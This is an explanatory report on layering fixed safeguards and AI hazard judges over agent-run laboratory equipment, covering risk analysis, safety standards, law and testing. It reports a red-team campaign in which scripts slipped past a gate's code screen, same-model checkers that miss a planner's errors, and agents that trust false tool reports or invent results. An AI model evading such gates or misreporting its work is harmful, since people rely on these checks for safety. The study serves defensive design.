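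According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the guarantee holds only if some available command can always satisfy the rule. Turning off the heater is enough if it is the only source of heat, but may not be if the reaction also gives off heat.

Suppose the reaction warms the flask by 2 K per minute at 70 °C and doubles in speed with every 10 °C, while full cooling removes 3 K per minute. With the heater and pump off and plenty of reagent left, the flask behaves like this:

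| Temperature (°C) | Fastest warming the rule allows (K per minute) | Warming with full cooling (K per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 74 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 76 | 0.4 | About 0 |
| 78 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| 80 | 0 | +1.0 |

Above about 76 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. At 78 °C, the flask warms at 0.5 K per minute, above the rule's limit of 0.2, and the filter cannot command any more cooling. The flask will pass 80 °C unless the reagent runs out first.

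Lowering the limit to 75 °C would restore the guarantee in this example, because full cooling can still bring the temperature down from any point below 75 °C. More generally, *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) recommends that designers shrink a chosen safe region when the controls are too weak to keep the system inside it, and shrink it most where the system drifts outward strongly or the controls are weak.

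Even the 75 °C limit depends on the cooling working. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) uses two limits. One keeps the reaction's heat within the cooling capacity, and the other restricts the temperature the mixture would reach if the cooling failed. The controller slows the feed to satisfy both, and the paper proves that this works in a simplified reactor model.

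The second limit would also catch the flask that was too cold, in which the full dose could heat the mixture by 200 K. With the flask at 0 °C and a limit of 80 °C, the filter would pause dosing once 40% of the dose had built up unreacted, about 38 minutes into the hour. It would also block any warming of the flask until more of the reagent had reacted. The filter would have to estimate the unreacted reagent from heat measurements, chemical analysis or a model of the reaction.

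### A judge that can only add stops

A fixed filter misses hazards its designers left out, and a model may notice some of these. Letting the model overrule the filter when a block looks like a mistake could do much more harm than good.

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 hazardous commands and blocks 990. If a model judge can only stop commands, and it catches half of the remaining ten, five get through. If the judge can also release blocked commands, and it wrongly releases 5% of the 990, about 50 more get through. The total would then be about 55, compared with ten if there were no judge.

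*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) builds the one-way rule into a series of checks on AI agents. Each check can change "allow" to "block", but none can change it back. This works when the checks run one after another, but the paper leaves simultaneous checks and crashes for future work. In a laboratory, the software shouldn't treat a judge's crash as approval of the command.

A model that can only stop experiments can't correct a rule that blocks safe ones. In the oxidant experiment, a strict incompatibility rule would have blocked 24 wells that were far too dilute to overheat. A model could recognise this and send the planned amounts to a fixed heat calculation, or explain the situation to a chemist. The calculation or the chemist could then clear the wells, so the model would contribute its knowledge without being able to override the rule.

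A model's hazard judgment adds protection only if people leave the fixed safeguards unchanged. If a laboratory raises a temperature limit because a model now monitors the experiment, it could become less safe than before.

### Rules that a model drafts in advance

A model that takes a minute to respond is too slow to stop a runaway reaction, but it can assess the hazards the day before the experiment. If it writes its conclusions as rules, a chemist can review them, and fixed code can apply them in a fraction of a second.

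*LabGuard*, published in June 2026, describes a system for turning written safety rules into runtime monitors. Suppose a manual says not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A language model converts this sentence into a form with six fields:

- the type of hazard
- the substances
- the condition to check
- the actions it applies to, such as pouring or mixing
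- the severity
- the response, such as blocking the action

Fixed software rejects forms that are incomplete or that it can't interpret, and turns the rest into monitors. No language model takes part while the robot is moving. If the robot tries to pour the acid into a container that the laboratory's records list as holding bleach, the monitor blocks the action.

The researchers tested the monitors on 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe and 30 safe:

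| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked forms | 54 | 4 |
| Forms written by a trained model | 41 | 7 |
| Text-pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |

The model's mistakes in translating rules led to 13 fewer unsafe scenarios being caught. Every version missed another 16 because the form couldn't express the necessary rules, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. A better model couldn't fix this without a better form. The flask that was too cold would probably have been missed for the same reason. The scoring also credited seven catches to a run with no safety layer, so some catches in the other runs may not be due to the rules.

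The conditions were the hardest part to translate. For rules from a kind of source absent from its training, the model identified the actions a rule covered fairly well, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time. That figure may somewhat understate the model's accuracy, because automatic scoring can treat equivalent conditions such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. But a monitor that used "below 30 °C" instead of the manual's "above 30 °C" would block the safe actions and allow the dangerous ones, so a chemist should check every condition.

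*LabGuard*'s main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from runs with model-written monitors. The first used the base model, and the second used a version with extra training and some fixed rules for recognising substances. The comparison shows that better translation helps, but it doesn't measure how much safer a guarded robot is than an unguarded one.

A smaller test in *LabGuard* compared a robot with and without the guard on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the robot completed the task in 40% of attempts instead of 10%. A fixed filter on the robot's movements cut violations to 0.9 by itself, so most of this reduction didn't depend on the written rules. A checker built from compiled monitors counted the violations, so the count could miss hazards that the guard also missed.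 All of *LabGuard*'s results come from simulation, without real chemicals, worn equipment or faulty sensors.

Model-written rules have also worked fairly well outside laboratories. In *AgentSpec* (2025), they stopped 87% of risky computer code and 96% of risky actions by agents that control a physical or simulated body. Most of the false alarms came from rules that were too rigid for vague requirements. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a tool that revises rules after people label past cases as safe or unsafe, and shows each revision as an edit that a person can inspect. This would be useful after a near-miss. A person should approve any edit that makes a rule more permissive, because a rule that fits past harmless cases may be too loose for new chemistry.

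The same model shouldn't both draft the rules and run the experiment without an outside check. An agent that assumes colder is always safer would probably set a maximum temperature but no minimum, then cool the flask to 0 °C without breaking its own rules.

### When the safeguards disagree

Combining safeguards means that they will sometimes give conflicting answers. The laboratory has to decide in advance which one wins, since a runaway reaction leaves no time to work it out. These rules would be reasonable for the stirred flask:

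| Disagreement | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the agent's command | The command doesn't run | The agent, and a person if it keeps trying |
| The filter passes a command but the judge objects | Dosing and heating stop, and stirring and cooling continue | A person, with the judge's reason |
| The judge considers a trip false | The trip stays in force until a person resets it | A person |
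| The judge gives no readable answer | No new dosing or heating starts | A person, if a second attempt fails |
| Two fixed safeguards conflict | The one that prevents the worse accident wins | A person, immediately |

Like the chromatography software, several other systems return refusals to the agent as errors. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), fixed code refuses any action that isn't possible in the current state, however the model words the request, and the model then makes a new plan. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a similar check that stops a laboratory robot's arm from picking up a pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. Telling only the agent is fine for mistakes like this. If the command was dangerous, the system should also alert a person, because the agent has misunderstood something and its next plan may repeat the misunderstanding in a form that the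 safeguard allows.

Conflicts between two fixed safeguards are rarer but can be serious. A leak detector may shut off the cooling water when a hot flask most needs it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. For most flasks, a runaway reaction is worse than a wet floor, so the cooling should stay on. If the flask stands next to a container of sodium, which reacts violently with water, the leak may be the greater danger. Somebody who knows what is in the room therefore has to decide which safeguard takes priority.

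Stopping everything is often the wrong response. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider about monitors that can only halt a program. They can enforce rules about what must never happen, but they can't make anything happen. On the flask, such a monitor could block a command to close the cooling valve, but it couldn't open the valve if the temperature began to rise.

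The judge's objection should therefore trigger a prepared safe state, which the backup controller in a Simplex design can provide. A ground vehicle, for example, can stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller may circle at a safe height.

Some commands should be outside the judge's control. If it mistakenly blocks a command to increase cooling, it could cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. One solution is to let the judge block only commands that add heat, pressure or material. Stirring needs more care. The judge shouldn't be able to stop a running stirrer, but it should be able to block a restart, because restarting a stirrer over unmixed reagent can set off a runaway, as it did at Griesheim.

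Entering the safe state at the wrong moment can be dangerous. Auto GCAS doesn't take over during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre could cause a collision. Similarly, if an alarm sounds while a robot arm is holding an open flask of acid, the arm should keep its grip and stay still rather than swing back to its home position.

The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, because a pilot is usually ready to take it. An unattended laboratory has nobody ready to take over, so a person should normally reset the backup before the agent regains control, as with a trip. A manual reset also prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth near a limit, which can wear out valves and motors.

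A model can still help choose the response. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a fast detector flags unusual surroundings for a robot. A slower language model then decides whether to start one of several recoveries engineers prepared, and the design allows for the model's delay. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) uses models to help plan new recoveries for robots and drones.

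Choosing from a prepared list seems more suitable for chemistry, where a recovery invented by the model could mix the wrong substances. The list might include keeping the flask cold, adding a quenching liquid or opening a vent. The backup should start its standard response at once and switch to another only if the model's choice arrives in time and passes a fixed check.

### The cost of caution

The rarer hazards are, the more harmless actions a judge blocks for each hazardous one. Suppose one action in 10,000 is hazardous and a judge wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions. Even if it never misses a hazard, it blocks about 100 harmless actions for each hazardous one, so about 99% of its blocks are mistakes.

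This can still be worthwhile. If each stop takes a person ten minutes to resolve, staff spend about 17 hours resolving stops for every hazard the judge catches. That time is well spent if the hazard could kill somebody, but hard to justify if it would only spoil a plate of samples.

The greater problem is that people may bypass the AI judge, as they do with interlocks. A judge that catches 95% of hazards but that people switch off half the time catches fewer than 48% overall. A judge that catches only 80% would prevent more accidents if it interrupted so rarely that people left it on.

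The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked doing no harm first among its requirements, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

The designers therefore measured when pilots would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash. A laboratory filter could similarly wait to intervene until just before it would be too late for the backup to work. This requires accurate knowledge of the process, and a wider margin for a reaction that nobody has measured.

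Fixed code can also reduce false blocks by choosing which actions the judge reviews. If only 2% of actions add heat, pressure or a reactive substance, the judge reviews 200 of every 10,000 and wrongly blocks about two. This works only if the code sends the hazardous action for review. If somebody has put acid in a bottle labelled "water", the code might treat a dangerous transfer as routine and not send it to the judge.

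Another option is to stop an action only when two judges both object. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and their mistakes are independent, there is only about one false stop per real hazard. But if each catches 90% of hazards, the pair will stop only 81%. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if both are language models trained on similar text.

Rules can also produce false blocks. *LabGuard*'s hand-checked rules flagged 4 of the 30 safe scenarios, or 13%, which would mean about 1,300 false stops per hazard at the same hazard rate. Thirty scripted scenarios are too few for a reliable estimate, and routine work may trigger the rules less often. A laboratory can get a better figure by running the rules or the judge for a few weeks and recording what they would have blocked, without blocking it. The existing safeguards stay in force during the trial, and a chemist can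 review the list before blocking is turned on.

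## Can a model's judgment count as a safety function under current standards and law?

A laboratory that adds an AI judge to its equipment has almost no support in current standards for saving money by fitting a less reliable cut-out. A language model can add protection to equipment that is safe enough without it, but there is no accepted way to show that it can replace a rated safeguard.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

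Chemical companies developed layer-of-protection analysis in the 1990s to work out how many safeguards a process needs. Before then, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), emotional appeals or one person's persistence had sometimes settled the question. The method multiplies how often a hazard would arise by the probability that each layer fails, then compares the result with a tolerable rate.

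Suppose the agent in the earlier oil bath example writes 1,000 heating plans a year, one of which would overheat the oil. To be cautious, we assume that overheated oil always catches fire.

| Step | Probability | Running total (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a plan that would overheat the oil | – | 1 |
| The authorization gate misses it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The cut-out fails | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
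| Somebody is close enough to be killed | 0.1 | 0.00009 |

The result is one death in about 11,000 years. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, UK guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, calls a scenario that could kill one person "broadly acceptable" below 0.00001 per year. Between that and 0.0001, the risk is tolerable only if the owner has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The oil bath falls in this middle band. A judge that really cut the risk tenfold would bring it to 0.000009, just inside the acceptable band, so the result depends on whether the judge counts. (The guidance has a separate and stricter test for one person's total risk from all hazards.)

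The first number in the table is the hardest to justify. For human errors, the method in the guidance is to multiply the number of times people do a task each year by the chance of a mistake, and the same calculation works for an agent. But a good record doesn't lift the limit, described earlier, on the reliability anyone may assume for an ordinary control system, so three years without an accident don't justify entering a zero. The guidance also cites a review which found that earlier analyses had left out some events that can start an accident, and listing them all is even harder when an agent invents procedures.

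### Does hazard judgment qualify as a layer?

A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer (IPL) only if it is specific to the hazard, independent, dependable and auditable. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies these tests to a low-level alarm on a pressure vessel. The alarm detects one hazard, has its own connections and hardware, works at least 90% of the time, and is easy to inspect.

Hazard judgment is useful largely because it isn't specific to one hazard. A laboratory can narrow it by asking the same question about every plan, such as whether any liquid will come close to the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. The answers are then easy to test, but ordinary code could often answer such a narrow question. A good test result also counts only for the hazard tested, because a safeguard may qualify as a protection layer in one scenario and not in another, as the consultancy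 Primatech points out.

The UK guidance adds that a layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. A judge that only posts a warning when nobody is there to respond doesn't meet the third requirement. If the judge acts by telling the gate to block a command, a single fault in the gate makes both fail.

An agent's checks on its own plans don't count as a layer because they aren't independent of the agent. The guidance discusses a similar case, software that reminds an operator when to stop filling a tank. The reminder isn't a layer because it relies on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. At most, it improves the estimate of how reliable that operator is. An agent's self-check might likewise reduce the number of dangerous plans in the first row of the table, but it isn't a separate layer with its own row.

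To reduce risk tenfold, a model must miss no more than 10% of the relevant hazards. In the LABSHIELD test, GPT-5.2 missed about 30% of the unsafe factors that experts had listed. Newer models would probably miss fewer, but they would have to do so during an experimental run, when models tend to overlook facts they read earlier.

A model has some advantages on the last test, auditability. The UK guidance lets people form part of a layer if the owner can demonstrate how well they perform, for instance through emergency exercises and some equivalent of the functional tests used on hardware. It doesn't exclude judgment, but it gives no credit for occasional, unplanned checks. A laboratory could put a model through hundreds of exercises overnight, more than any operator would tolerate. As with any hazard test, the laboratory would have to repeat the exercises whenever the model, the prompt or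 the tools change.

### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose a planning agent makes a dangerous error in one plan out of 100. An independent checker that misses 10% of errors would let through one dangerous plan in 1,000.

Now suppose the checker runs on the same model as the planner. It still misses 10% of errors in general, but 60% of the planner's own, because the false information that led to them also affects its checks. Six dangerous plans in 1,000 get through, so the checker reduces the risk by a factor of 1.7 instead of ten. A laboratory that tested this checker on hazards written by chemists would measure the 10% miss rate and not detect the 60% rate.

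The 60% is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the figure for laboratory plans, but shared errors are common in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are substantially more alike when the models share a developer or base architecture. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Buying the checker from a different company should therefore help, but perhaps less with each new generation of models.

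*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, if two checkers each miss 10% of hazards, about 2.9% of hazards would get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Agreement between two models is also weak evidence that a plan is safe. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims they judged. Reading the models' internal signals instead of their answers cut this to 9.1%. The rate fell because the judgments were more accurate, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

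### What the standards say about AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the standards for process plants (IEC 61511) and machinery apply its principles to their sectors. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

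The new edition relies on a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Indian standards body has reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand.
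- Class II needs additional methods and tests, but these can achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III is AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

According to the technical report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III. A small network trained to recognise one kind of spill might reach Class II. A general language model that judges any plan in any laboratory probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can specify in advance everything it should do.

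BSI, the UK standards body, gives the proposed scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, its notice of the 2025 draft. The standard would cover Class I, and Class II in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note about the hardware that runs such software. A laboratory could therefore buy a computer with a safety integrity level, but that level would not extend to a Class III model running on it. BSI's notice for the software part, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is less clear about Classes II and III, so the published text will need checking.

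The new specification is also unfinished. The German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as a project that will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, in April 2026.

In June 2026, IEC issued a new collection of all parts of IEC 61511, its standard for process plants. The catalogue entry doesn't list any changes, so anyone who wants to rely on a model in a plant should check the new text for rules on AI. The UK guidance, which uses an older edition, lets owners claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for instrumented protection that doesn't comply with the standard, and they must justify whatever figure they claim.

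The technical report also assigns levels according to the AI's role. Level A is AI inside a safety system, Level B is AI used only to develop one, Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and Level D is AI separated well enough to have no effect on it. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. A judge that can only stop actions fits this description if the flask is already safe enough without it. For Class III, however, the technical report identifies no sufficient methods at Levels A to C. The laboratory can still install the judge, but it should do its calculation as if the judge were absent.

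The agent that runs the experiment may also belong at Level C, even if it has no connection to the cut-out. The technical report's example of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An agent that keeps heating oil to its limit does this.

Assessors are more likely to credit a model's knowledge once people have turned it into a fixed rule. According to the technical report, people sometimes extract knowledge from an AI model and rebuild it as traditional software. An assessor can treat a permissive written this way like any other code.

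### Who has to comply?

These standards bind a laboratory only when a law, regulator or contract gives them force. The main safety laws differ for plants, machine makers and laboratories:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, above set quantities | Seveso III Directive, above set quantities |
| Machine maker | No general approval before sale; OSHA mainly regulates the employer who uses the machine | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, from 20 January 2027 |
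| Research laboratory | OSHA's Laboratory Standard | Directives on chemical agents and work equipment |

Machine makers in the EU face the most specific rule on AI. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists products that need assessment by an outside body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that this also covers machines with such systems built in, and interprets the wording to include AI-based safety systems. The wording most clearly fits a component that keeps learning in use, and less clearly fits a model whose training has ended or one that only keeps notes between sessions. A manufacturer planning to sell a language model as a safety component would be wise to ask an assessment body early whether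 the rule applies.

An EU law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed rules. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards prepared under the AI Act.

**Research laboratories** mostly fall outside the rules for plants because they hold too little material. The American plant standard, for example, generally applies from 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid, with lower thresholds for some listed chemicals. For laboratories, OSHA's Laboratory Standard requires a written chemical hygiene plan that states which procedures need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could list certain agent-run experiments there, which would make its authorization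 gate part of a legally required plan. But the standard mainly covers exposure to harmful chemicals, not explosions, and CSB criticised this gap after the Texas Tech accident. Federal OSHA also doesn't cover state universities, although some states' own programmes do, and its rules generally don't cover students who aren't employees.

In the EU, the Chemical Agents Directive requires employers to assess and reduce chemical risks, and the Work Equipment Directive requires them to provide safe equipment. Both apply to laboratories that employ people, whether a person or an AI writes the procedure. The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. A research group that builds a permanent robot cell for its own use may not qualify for this exemption, and could then have the legal duties of a manufacturer.

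None of these laws sets a safety integrity level for laboratory experiments or forbids using an AI model to judge hazards. They leave the employer responsible for choosing adequate safeguards. After an accident, an employer would find it hard to defend a calculation that credited an untested model with reducing risk tenfold.

### Should a model get any credit?

The case for giving a model's judgment no credit starts with the difficulty of proving independence. The UK guidance describes companies that, because of this difficulty, give no credit to any further layer that runs through a control system that has already failed in the scenario. Language models are harder to analyse than control systems, and too much credit can be dangerous. Suppose the owner of the oil bath credits a judge with a factor of ten and fits a cut-out with a failure probability of 0.09 instead of 0.009. The calculated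 risk is unchanged. But if the judge actually misses 60% of the agent's errors, the risk is 0.00054 per year, which is six times the calculated figure and above the range the guidance calls tolerable.

Others argue that giving no credit wastes useful protection. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls it pessimistic to disregard a partly dependent layer but warns that treating it as independent may be too optimistic. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) notes that layers are often "almost" independent, sharing only a utility such as electricity or cooling water. Both papers concern industrial plants, and nobody seems to have made the same argument for language models in these terms, although Radpour's case for using an imperfect model alongside a person comes close. There is also a precedent with people, since analysts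 routinely credit an operator's response to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk.

Laboratories could answer the main objection on each side by testing the checker on the planner's real errors and giving it partial credit based on the miss rate. With a miss rate of 60%, the oil bath's risk falls from 0.00009 to 0.000054 per year, which is still in the middle band. Even a miss rate of 15% would leave the risk slightly above the acceptable level. For now, this credit would seldom change which cut-out a laboratory needs.

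The owner can still include a judge that gets no credit in the calculation. When the risk falls in the middle band, the owner must take every reasonably practicable measure to reduce it. A judge that stops four in ten of the agent's dangerous plans, at little cost and with few false stops, could well be one of those measures.

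## How is a combined design verified?

A laboratory can use a failure probability in a risk calculation only if it has evidence for the figure, whether it describes a cut-out or an AI judge. For a design that combines fixed safeguards with a model's judgment, collecting the evidence takes five steps:

1. List the hazards, including those that arise only when equipment fails or somebody makes a mistake.
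2. Assign each hazard to a safeguard, and state what the safeguard must do and how quickly.
3. Test each safeguard alone.
4. Test the whole system while deliberately causing faults.
5. Control changes, so that nobody alters a limit, a model or a reagent without repeating the tests it affects.

Assigning hazards to safeguards often reveals, before any testing, that some hazards have no safeguard except the model. Each safeguard needs its own test because one can mask another's failure. If a permissive blocks every dangerous dose, the temperature trip never has to act, and a test of the whole system will pass even if the trip's relay has welded shut.

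The kind of evidence depends on the safeguard. A laboratory can prove claims about fixed logic, but it has to test sensors and valves physically, and it can only estimate a model's reliability from a sample.

### What can be proved

A permissive with three yes-or-no conditions has eight possible combinations, so a technician can try them all. With 30 conditions there are about a billion combinations, and the result may also depend on what happened earlier. According to *PLCverif* (2022), which describes a tool built at the particle physics laboratory CERN, even automated testing can't cover every case for such controllers.

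CERN's tool uses model checking. It translates the control program into a mathematical model, then searches the model's reachable states for any that break a stated requirement, such as "the pump never runs while the stirrer is off". According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), model checking found safety violations in a CERN accelerator interlock that had passed manual review. Some programs have too many states to search, but the permissives for one flask should have few enough.

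The proof applies to the model of the logic, not to the equipment. It may show that the pump loses its permission whenever the "stirrer running" signal is off, but the signal wire could still be on the wrong terminal. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe this mismatch between model and equipment as a more basic problem than mistakes in the proof, which better techniques can reduce. The guarantee from a control barrier function has the same limit. In *Safe-SDL*, it depends on equations for how the equipment behaves. The flask can overheat despite a correct proof if the reaction releases twice as much heat as the equations assume.

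### What needs a physical test

Sensors, valves, relays and emergency stops can all fail in ways that a model of the logic leaves out, so the equipment needs physical tests too. Many of these can use water. To test the flask's temperature trip, a technician can warm the water past the limit and check that the pump and heater stop while the stirrer and cooling continue. The test should also measure how long the pump and heater take to stop.

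The technician should press the emergency stop while the agent is sending commands, and then confirm that a new command can't restart the pump. Nobody had tested the emergency stop in the chromatography campaign described earlier.

Repeating a physical test many times doesn't always add much evidence. Opening and closing a valve 300 times in one night would show little about whether it will stick after six months without moving. Estimating the failure probability of such parts requires records of many similar devices, combined with regular proof tests.

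Some situations, such as a runaway reaction, are too dangerous to create for a test. Engineers can instead simulate the flask and connect the real controller to the simulation to test how it responds, a method known as hardware-in-the-loop testing.

### How many trials?

Suppose a judge misses a fraction p of hazards. The chance that it catches all of n independent test hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule:

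95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, if there were no failures in n trials

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The table also shows how good a system must be to have a 90% chance of passing.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | True rate that gives a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.00035 |
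| 0.001 | 3,000 | 0.000035 |

A system therefore needs a true failure rate almost 30 times lower than the claimed rate to be likely to pass. A judge that misses one hazard in 200 meets a claim of 0.01, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. A longer test can allow for a few failures. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n for n trials, so a claim of 0.01 needs about 475 trials. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/n, so the same claim needs about 630.

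The trials also have to be independent. If a laboratory writes 30 hazardous plans and rewords each one ten times, it has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, because a model that overlooks a hazard in one wording will often overlook it in the others. Every trial used to measure how often the model misses hazards must contain one, because even a thousand ordinary runs may contain none.

Testers also have to define failure carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the 3/n rule for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. In a flask experiment, a run in which half the reagent built up and then happened to react slowly should count as a failure, even though nothing burst.

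Littlewood and Strigini show how quickly this kind of testing becomes impractical. For an observer with no other information about a system, they calculate the chance that it will run for a further time t after t₀ hours without failure:

chance of no failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about six weeks, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. Its chance of getting through the next year is only about 10%. An observer with good prior evidence can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior evidence rather than the test.

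Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. A repair can introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair doesn't fully apply afterwards.

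In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the software that marks each run as a pass or a failure is right. For example, if that software misses one failure in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound of about 0.00125 on the probability of failure per trial, instead of 0.001. More trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the software can't detect. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that, contrary to a common misreading, their earlier work set no fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect.

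A laboratory can usually run 300 simulated trials and may be able to run 3,000. It would need three million to support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million, so protection against the worst accidents has to come from simpler safeguards that engineers can analyse part by part.

### Attacking a gate to find its limits

Wang and colleagues tested their trapped-ion gate by trying to get past it. They ran 1,932 scripts through the full approval process on the University of Maryland's control system, with no trapped ions providing feedback, and about 250 tests of the gate's internal parts. A language model or a person wrote each script and predicted how the gate should respond. The researchers believe this was the first systematic attack on a safety filter for physical laboratory equipment.

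The gate rejected every direct attempt to push a listed device past its limit. Nobody managed to reuse a single-use permit or alter the record of decisions. The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration programs among the scripts.

By the 3/n rule, 631 approvals without a false block give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the false-block rate. That bound applies to real work only if the 631 scripts are independent and typical of what the agent will write. The scripts cover cooling, spectroscopy and similar calibrations. The gate rejects programs whose operations depend on measurements, so a chemistry laboratory that needs such programs could see many more false blocks.

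Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of false blocks to the gate's fixed rules. Fixed rules make the gate consistent, but a rule that is too strict will block the same harmless script every time. Running one script repeatedly therefore adds no evidence about false blocks, and the tests need to include different scripts.

The campaign can't provide a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attackers wrote scripts to find weaknesses and the share of scripts that got through depends on how they chose to attack. The campaign did reveal the two gaps described earlier, one in the code screen and one in the tool that can run unreviewed files. It also showed that the simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices.

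The scripts that got past the code screen used programming constructions that appeared in none of the 631 legitimate scripts. The researchers therefore propose replacing the screen's deny-list with an allow-list, and would then have to measure false blocks again. They also plan a long unattended run to find out how often an agent writes such code in normal work.

### Testing the whole system with faults

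Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. With simulated instruments, a laboratory can do this without endangering anybody, for example by making a thermometer's reading stick or a valve fail to respond to a command.

Some of the most useful faults to test are silent. For example, an agent sends "open the cooling valve" and the software replies "success", but the valve stays shut. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, created the same kind of fault in simulated airline bookings, where the software reported that it had changed a booking when it hadn't. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It had seen the unchanged booking beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never looked in 57.

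These figures measure two problems separately, which a test that counts only final failures can't do. An agent that never checks the valve needs software that reads the flow sensor automatically, while one that sees zero flow and still proceeds needs a fixed rule that stops it.

Small interface details can strongly affect whether agents rely on a false report. In a comparison of 115 matched runs, removing a cue to read the booking back increased the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115. Agents can also overlook a contradiction within a single message. When He and colleagues changed a return flight's date to fall before the outbound flight, agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. A simple program could have caught the error by comparing the two dates, and a laboratory could likewise use fixed code to check whether its readings are physically consistent.

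*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test program that injects 12 types of fault into the replies an agent gets from its software tools, and can replay the same fault after a repair. Each of five agent set-ups passed between 77 and 105 of 120 tests. On average, they passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed and 48% of tests in which it returned bad data. A laboratory should therefore inject plausible wrong readings as well as obvious errors. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent a result even after an error message, so obvious errors still need testing.

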